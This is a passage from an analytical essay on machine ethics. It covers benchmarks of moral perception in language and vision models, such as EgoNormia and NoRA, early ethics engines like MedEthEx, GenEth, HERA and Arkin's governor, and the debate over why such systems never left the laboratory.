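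The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later evidence is more favourable. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), Kilov and four colleagues added morally irrelevant noise to test cases. The noise changed the format and level of detail of the models' answers more than their moral content. The method compares the meaning of a model's answers with and without the noise. It is easy to repeat because it needs no human answers as a standard, but a model that missed the same important feature every time would also look stable.

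### The feature problem

In *Position* (August 2026), Kierans, Dutt and colleagues argued that evaluations of moral reasoning generally neglect this step. They distinguish testing whether a model's answers match the values of some population from testing whether it can apply a moral theory's principles to the relevant features of a case and derive a justified verdict. A model could do either without the other, and most existing tests measure the first.

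Kierans and colleagues call selecting relevant features the "feature problem" and say that current approaches offer no general method for solving it. They cite Kwon and colleagues' procedure, which they say works in controlled settings but does not carry over to new situations. Evaluations are similarly limited because models can get credit only for features that the designers anticipated. Kierans and colleagues rate even MoReBench, a benchmark that marks models' reasoning against detailed criteria for each scenario, as only partly testing whether a model can tell what is morally salient.

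This limits what a good score can show. Suppose a designer writes a scenario about a nurse who lies to a patient and prepares marking criteria for honesty, consent and harm. A model's score would be the same whether or not its answer mentioned that the patient was too deaf to have followed the conversation.

Kierans and colleagues hope that better formal representations of moral theories would help, because many theories specify which features are relevant. That would narrow the search for relevant features, but it would not answer Dancy's objection that the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another.

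### From video to a decision

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person videos of everyday life. The model sees the frames leading up to a decision, then chooses the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the wish to help conflicts with the need to stay safe, and the right answer is to get to dry ground first. People got both the action and the justification right 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.7 per cent for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

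The researchers also tested models without the video. In one condition the models had only the question, and in another they had a detailed written description of the scene, which Gemini 1.5 Flash had produced from the video. The second condition separates a learned describer from the model that judges. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model got both parts right.

| Judging model | Question only | Written description | Video |
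|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2 | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.1 | 36.5 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | Not tested |

In the first row, the same model wrote the description and then judged from it, and it scored 27 points lower with its own description than with the video. GPT-4o, given the same descriptions, scored below the 25.3 that a program would get by giving the same answer to every question. Rezaei and colleagues concluded that language fails to capture things such as spatial relationships and visible emotions.

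That explanation must be incomplete, because DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, did much better with the same descriptions. o3-mini almost matched Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with the video. The descriptions therefore contained a good deal of information that the weaker judges failed to use. o3-mini still scored more than 50 points below people who had watched the videos.

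Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' explanations for 100 of the questions and attributed more than 70 per cent of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25 per cent to perception. They counted misinterpreting a situation as a reasoning failure, however, so the larger figure includes some failures of description. In one clip, o3-mini took housework for entertainment and overlooked that the women in it needed help. A model can recognise every object in the room and still make that mistake, because it has failed to select what matters.

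Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to review EgoNormia's preferred answers and found frequent disagreement, often because an answer gave too little weight to safety. The researchers also objected to the multiple-choice format, since agents in the real world aren't given a list of actions to choose from.

Li and colleagues' own benchmark requires a model to watch about five seconds of video and list the visible facts, the reasons those facts support, and the actions those reasons support. Its main set has 190 clips, which people annotated, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. An annotation lists, on average, about seven facts, five reasons and three reasonable actions. Li and colleagues scored 12 models from 0 to 1 on how closely the models' answers matched the annotations.

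Models usually scored highest on the facts and often lowest on the range of reasonable actions. GPT-5.2, which had the highest overall score, scored 0.42 for facts, 0.38 for connecting facts and reasons to the right actions, and 0.37 for the actions themselves. Qwen3-VL 30B had a wider gap, with 0.40 for facts and 0.28 for actions. The older ethics engines never had this problem because a person or a designer always supplied the list of actions.

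Models also recognised relevant facts without using them. In a badminton clip, the person with the camera has picked up the shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby player. Qwen3-VL 8B identified the game but overlooked the outstretched hand. It proposed serving the shuttlecock over the net, based on how rallies usually go.

These scores are useful for comparing models and parts of the task, but a score of 0.42 does not mean that a model found 42 per cent of the facts. When three people each named one action for the same 30 clips, their average match with the annotations was 0.257. All 12 models scored higher on their chosen actions across the full set. This comparison was not controlled, and it mainly suggests that several actions are often reasonable and that no annotation lists them all.

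Neither benchmark passes its descriptions to an ethics engine, and almost all the footage comes from people's cameras. But Rezaei and colleagues also tried 11 questions about video from a robot assistant. GPT-4o answered one correctly, or five when also given similar examples from EgoNormia, while people answered eight. Eleven questions are too few to establish much. The EgoNormia videos also had no sound, and a robot would need sound to know that a resident had said he would take his tablet later.

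### Detecting, selecting and grading with trained models

Detecting has improved the most. The value-driven robot had to record a patient's answer as either a refusal or no refusal, whereas a language model given his words could record that he had asked to wait until after lunch, even if nobody had listed postponement as a possible answer. But better recognition doesn't supply facts that are absent from the scene. A vision model may read the label on a bottle of tablets, but someone still has to ask the patient why he doesn't want them, or look up what happened the last time he missed a dose.

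Language models have improved the selection of features in one respect, since they can propose ones that no programmer entered, such as a patient's silence. But much of the selection has moved to the people who write vignettes, design sets of scenarios, and word prompts or action plans. It is also harder to inspect. Anyone could read MedEthEx's three duties and object that one was missing, whereas a language model has no such list, and the features it selects may change with the prompt.

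Grading has shifted from people to models more than it has improved. GPT-4's ratings are about as useful as people's for predicting what people will say, but researchers chose the scale and the weights come from people's answers. Researchers can check an estimate of a window's cost against its market price, but they have no such check for how badly a child needed to jump into a pool. When a model and a person rate that need differently, neither the scenario nor the rule settles who is right. Training the model to agree with the average person would remove most of the disagreement but bring back the problem with Tay.

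## Why the systems stayed in the laboratory

Developers made several ethics engines available to the public, but an engine that people can try is still far from one that a hospital or company relies on. Anderson and Anderson made GenEth free to download, though only for Mac OS X, and put a demonstration of MedEthEx online. Lindner and colleagues published HERA's code. The table shows how far each of the main systems got.

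| System | Input | Who supplied it | Where it was tested | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Coded reasons, relationships and actions | A coder | Marks from five ethicists | McLaren planned an ethics tutor based on it or on SIROCCO |
| SIROCCO | Dated facts in a restricted language | A transcriber | Retrieval tests on engineering cases | As for Truth-Teller |
| MedEthEx | Six duty levels | The user, by answering questions | The 14 cases not used in training | Online demonstration; EthEl reused its principle |
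| EthEl | Two grades and three times | A physician | Demonstration on a Nao robot | The value-driven robot followed it |
| GenEth | Duty levels for pairs of actions | An ethicist | 28 questions to five ethicists | Free download |
| Value-driven robot | Ten true-or-false perceptions | Sensors and data entered at the start | Simulation and a Nao robot | Still in development in 2019 |
| Ethical governor | Statements about the target and its surroundings | A simulator and the research team | Simulated air missions | Arkin did not know whether the military would use it |
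| Consequence engine | Positions of the robots and the hole | A tracking system and the research team | An arena with small robots | Further laboratory research |
| HERA | Causal models with values | Whoever wrote the model | Worked examples | Public code, later re-implemented as Juno |

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Winfield wrote that no explicit ethical agent was in real-world use and that the only ones in existence were a handful of proof-of-concept prototypes in laboratories. He was thinking mainly of robots. The published accounts of the adviser programs describe tests with ethicists or stored cases, and none mentions use by a hospital or an engineering firm. Somebody may have used GenEth in a classroom without writing about it, but there is no sign that any organisation came to depend on one of these systems.

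*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 49 papers that described 48 ethical machines. More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest used tests or formal proofs in about equal numbers. The field had no benchmarks and no agreement on what the correct output was. Only about one machine in five had a user interface. The survey also included designs detailed enough to build, so some of the 48 machines may never have run.

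Of the 48 machines, 13 (about 27 per cent) processed their input automatically. If preparing the input had been the only obstacle, some of these 13 should have left the laboratory, but by Winfield's account none had. This is a weak test, because Tolmeijer and colleagues counted simulated sensor data as well as real data. Some of the 13 may have received tidy facts from a simulator, as Arkin's aircraft did.

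### The case for missing descriptions

Corti, an AI system without an ethics engine, is the basis for one of the best arguments that situation descriptions were the obstacle. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) described it in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. Corti listens to emergency calls, estimates from the caller's speech and breathing how likely a heart attack is, and passes the estimate to a human operator, who decides what to do.

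Alejandro Rosas of the National University of Colombia, one of Poulsen's co-authors, argued that Corti could send an ambulance by itself once it judged the facts in its small field as reliably as a person. It would need no moral reasoning, because one simple, undisputed rule covers the case. On his account, a person still makes the decision only because Corti is not yet good enough at establishing the facts.

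Arkin's governor has a widely accepted rule but no proven way to recognise a civilian. Briggs's one-rule robot showed that even a perfect rule is not enough. The legal predictor IBP was less accurate when a program, rather than a person, read the cases.

### Ethicists' intuitions as data

A rival explanation is that the rules were not good enough to use. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim argued along these lines against the Andersons, although they credited the couple with doing more than anyone else to develop the field. The Andersons followed Ross, who regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of natural science. The Andersons' programs learned principles from ethicists' judgements about particular cases.

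Hooker and Kim objected that an intuition is not an argument, and that morally irrelevant details can sway it. They also found it inconsistent to build machines because human judgement is unreliable and then train them on that judgement. They doubted that professional ethicists have better intuitions than other people, but acknowledged that the review they cited compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not study their intuitions.

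Hooker and Kim also criticised how the Andersons handled autonomy. Suppose a company gives false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, they argued, the system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at -10,001 to forbid the lie. With one shareholder, -2 would be enough. But the weight given to her autonomy should not depend on how many people would profit from her imprisonment.

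This calculation assumes that the system adds the duties together, which MedEthEx does not do. One condition in its principle favours any action that scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy, regardless of the other duties. If telling the truth scores 2 for autonomy and lying scores -2, the difference is 4, so the principle protects the manager however many shareholders there are. MedEthEx learned this principle from cases of refused treatment, so nobody should expect it to handle corporate fraud well. The principle would also forbid the lie even if it would save ten thousand lives, because each duty gets a single score covering everyone affected.

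The objection to intuitions raises a fair question about whether the rules were justified. It does less to explain why nobody adopted them, since hospitals already rely on the intuitions of experienced staff. Hooker and Kim's approach replaces intuitions with the generalization principle from the ambulance example, but it too remained a proposal without a working system.

Tolmeijer and colleagues found practical faults in the rules. Almost three quarters of the papers proposed a general approach instead of one for a particular field, so few systems available in 2020 had rules written for hospitals, for example. Almost no system allowed for differences between cultures or let users influence the output. Tolmeijer and colleagues warned that an ethical machine is of no use if its users do not accept it.

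MedEthEx was one of those few, and ethicists agreed with its verdicts. If disputed rules had been the main obstacle, MedEthEx should have had a better chance than the rest, but it got no further than a demonstration.

Rules for self-driving cars are a harder case. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins pointed out that not everyone would agree that a car should drive off a cliff and kill its passenger to save five people in another car. The Andersons would keep machines from acting on their own in such cases, but Hooker and Kim replied that a machine may be unable to avoid the choice, since doing nothing is a choice too. Rosas thought the law should settle these cases and designers should build the answer into the car.

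### Safety guards and a fourth glass of wine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that nobody needs moral machines. Sensors stop lift doors from closing on people, and guards cover the blades of lawn mowers. Where such features are not enough, people restrict where they use a machine, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Microwaves work in hospitals, where lives are at stake, without reasoning about ethics. The two critics called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield thought this was premature because nobody had started to develop such products commercially.

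The Andersons replied that ethics involves more than preventing harm. A robot looking after a small child might be right to push him over, even if it hurts him a little, to stop him running in front of a car. They also pointed to the shortage of human carers, and argued that machines whose actions matter ethically are coming anyway. Fabio Fossa, another of Poulsen's co-authors, imagined a very weak patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating. A robot that goes on feeding her without ever hurting her is perfectly safe, but it is arguably doing something wrong.

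These examples show that safety and ethics can differ, but not that a robot needs an ethics engine to behave well. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked what a robot should do if an elderly person at home wants a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons answered that respect for the person's autonomy conflicts with the duty to prevent harm, the kind of dilemma their learned principles resolve. But they added that the person's doctor might have told the robot to contact her if the person had more than a certain number of drinks within a set number of hours, and the robot would then have an instruction to follow.

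It is sensible to have the doctor set a limit on the patient's drinks, but in doing so she has already weighed his pleasure against his health. The robot needs only a clock, a count of the drinks and her limit, which leaves no decision for the engine to make.

Rosas called machines built this way implicit ethical agents, as Moor had, and gave the cash machine as an example. He thought designers could build a care robot the same way if it dealt with a limited range of facts and needed only a few moral rules.

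EthEl fits this description well. In the example of the tablet due at nine, the physician could have got the same behaviour by setting an alarm for eleven and an automatic message for one. The principle works out the times in the same way for every patient, but that advantage may not be worth much to a busy clinic. The Andersons themselves reported in 2007 that medication reminder machines were already in use and adapted their reminders to the patient's circumstances without weighing any duties.

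When sensors could easily establish the facts and people agreed on the rule, designers could build the behaviour directly into the machine without an ethics engine. An explicit principle would be most useful in places with too many possible situations to list beforehand, such as the care home in the Andersons' imagined day, but machines also had the most trouble describing what was going on in those places. Ethics engines were therefore most likely to succeed in settings where situations varied but the facts were easy to detect, and such settings seem to be rare.

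### Liability

Fear of legal liability may also have deterred buyers. The Andersons acknowledged in 2007 that some critics wondered who would deploy such systems given that risk. They answered that autonomous machines already created the liability and that machine ethics was a way to reduce it.

MedEthEx's principle might have worried a hospital's lawyers because it recommends accepting a fully autonomous refusal of treatment even if the patient will die. Doctors make this decision case by case and can explain each one, but a hospital that installed the program would have adopted a written policy for all patients. Winfield raised another risk. He and Vanderelst had shown that changing less than one line of code could make an ethical robot competitive or aggressive, because all its ethical rules were in a few lines.

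There is little direct evidence that liability kept these systems in the laboratory. Neither the critics nor the defenders gave an example of a company or hospital that wanted an ethics engine and decided against it on legal advice. Liability could have become the main obstacle only once somebody wanted to buy such a system.

### Prototypes by design

Perhaps the systems stayed in the laboratory because their makers wanted them there. Winfield considered his work a scientific project to find out whether a computer could model moral behaviour at all, which makes the consequence engine more like experimental apparatus than a product. He doubted the wisdom of using such machines in the real world, and he concluded from the virtual hole experiment that robots do not resolve dilemmas better than people.

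Research funding also tends to keep systems in the laboratory. The Andersons' universities and the US National Science Foundation supported the work on GenEth. Grants like these usually pay for a working demonstration and some papers, but seldom for years of maintenance and customer support. Few researchers published their code, according to Tolmeijer and colleagues, so others could not easily continue their projects.

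This explanation fits some of the other systems less well. The US Army paid for Arkin's governor, McLaren planned a tutor for students, and the Andersons wrote in 2019 that they were "developing and deploying" principles for autonomous systems. Even where the aims were modest, researchers may have kept them modest because they knew anything more ambitious would fail.

### Advisers and the work of describing

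The adviser systems are the best test of whether perception was the obstacle, because their users could perceive the situation for them. A doctor using MedEthEx could see the patient, talk to him and answer the program's questions, and an engineer could have written up her own case for SIROCCO. Neither the advisers nor the robots spread, which suggests that machines' inability to perceive situations was not the whole problem.

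Defenders of the description explanation could reply that the work of describing cases was the obstacle, whoever did it. This reply is convincing for SIROCCO. An engineer would have had to transcribe her whole case to get a list of principles and past cases that might bear on it, when she could have telephoned a colleague instead. The Andersons noted in 2007 that SIROCCO did worse than an ethics review board given the same task.

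The reply is much weaker for MedEthEx, because a doctor could have answered its questions in a few minutes and would have thought about them anyway.

Descriptions may also have held the advisers back by leaving the engine little to add, since a description detailed enough for the engine already contained most of the moral judgement. A machine that produced the description would save the doctor some typing, but it would not make the engine's reasoning any more useful. It would help more if its description was better than the doctor's, for example if it noticed that the patient had misunderstood the word "chronic".

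### Has adoption followed the language models?

So far, language models allow only a partial test of whether the labour of describing cases kept people from using advisers. An engineer can now give a model her notes and get a structured description in seconds. Models handle prose much better than live scenes, so if that labour was the obstacle, text-based advisers should be the first to benefit.

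The examples so far, such as ProEthica and the system in which GPT-4 rated features for a separate judge, are research projects that have not visibly been adopted. Chatbot companies have mostly trained the model itself to respond acceptably, without adding a separate ethics engine to check its judgements.

It is too early to conclude that descriptions never mattered, because most of these projects date from 2024 or later and hospitals take longer than that to adopt far simpler software. Language models also now compete with these systems. A model that can describe a case can usually give an opinion on it too, so an engineer who no longer has to transcribe her case may simply ask the model what to do. In Kwon and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-4 alone was about as accurate as GPT-4 combined with a separate judge.

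An explicit engine still has the advantage of rules that anyone can inspect and that it applies the same way every time. This may matter more as organisations give models more serious decisions. If engines do spread for this reason, the cause will be new demand for inspectable rules as well as better descriptions of situations.

Robots do not yet provide a good test of this explanation, because vision models still miss much of what matters in a scene. A care home that decided against an explicit ethics engine for its robot today could have the same reason as in 2012, which is that the robot cannot describe the situation well enough for the engine to use.

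### Where description ends and judgement begins

The Andersons' method makes it hard to tell the descriptions from the rules, and therefore to blame either one. In a passage that Hooker and Kim quoted, the Andersons explained that they relied on ethicists' intuitions to determine both how far each action satisfied or violated the duties and which action was preferable. The same kind of judgement therefore supplied both the input and the correct output.

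Suppose two ethicists both think MedEthEx should accept the refusal of the man who has convinced himself that he has no cancer. One changes the harm in the description from "some" to "none" because she thinks chemotherapy only offers a benefit. The other keeps the description but changes the rule so that only severe harm or a great benefit justifies a second attempt to persuade a patient. Both versions now accept the refusal, so this case alone can't show whether the original description or the original rule was wrong.

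The two ethicists' versions disagree in another case. A woman with an irrational fear of bandages refuses a dressing for a cut that may become mildly infected. The first ethicist's version still recommends trying again, because some harm is at stake and its rule has not changed, while the second's accepts her refusal. People can therefore tell the two versions apart if they grade many cases consistently and do not adjust the grades to get the verdicts they want. A good safeguard would be to have one group grade the cases and another judge them, without either seeing the other's answers.

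Even then, moral theory affects what the graders write down. Hooker and Kim gave the example of someone who plans to cross a road to catch a bus as soon as no cars are coming. A bystander who pulls her back violates her autonomy if the road is clear, but not if a car she has not noticed is about to hit her, because then he has not interfered with anything she planned.

A grader who thinks of autonomy as freedom from physical interference might enter -1 in both situations and rely on the duty to prevent harm to outweigh it when the car is coming. Hooker and Kim would enter no violation when the car is coming, but they and the grader would both approve of the rescue. They disagree about what autonomy is, which is a question of moral theory, but the disagreement changes only how they describe the situation, not the rule.

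Rosas's built-in designs have the same difficulty. He wrote that a patient's needs are just facts, which a robot could pick up from cues such as a spoken request. This is true of some needs, such as a thirsty patient's need for water. But if a lonely patient asks the robot to stay for another hour while someone else is waiting for lunch, the designer must already have decided whether company counts as a need and how it compares with food.

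The overlap is smaller for some inputs than for others. People with opposite views on speeding would read the same number from a speedometer, and most would agree that a tablet is still in its box, but they might disagree on whether a brother's presence at the bedside amounts to pressure. Better sensors would supply the missing inputs if these were like the speedometer reading. But if they were like the judgment about pressure, people would still disagree about ethics after the machine had established every physical fact, and calling this purely a problem of description would be misleading.

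### What a perfect describer would have changed

A system acting in an open setting cannot apply its rules without a description of what is happening, so it needs a component that supplies one. But the lack of this component was not necessarily the main reason the systems stayed in the laboratory. That depends on how much would have changed if they had had it.

If each research team had had a tool in 2012 that described physical facts flawlessly and reported what people had said and intended, the value-driven robot would have gained a great deal when it appeared a few years later. It could have told a vitamin from a heart drug and a postponement from a refusal, and a care home might have agreed to a trial. The governor would have had its most important missing part, but armies and governments would still have had to decide whether they wanted armed robots that chose when to fire.

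MedEthEx would have changed much less, since the doctor could already describe her patient. Winfield's laboratory robot would have been better, but he would have had the same doubts about using it elsewhere. HERA's users would have known exactly what Mr Smith believed and whether the lie would get him to exercise. They would still have had to choose a value for his false belief, and the utilitarian principle and the principle of double effect would still have conflicted.

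If the teams had instead received rules that everyone accepted, HERA would have benefited most, because its theories would no longer have given conflicting answers. MedEthEx would have changed little, since ethicists already agreed with its verdicts. The governor already took its rules from the laws of war, and it would still have had no reliable way to tell whether a man with his hands raised was surrendering.
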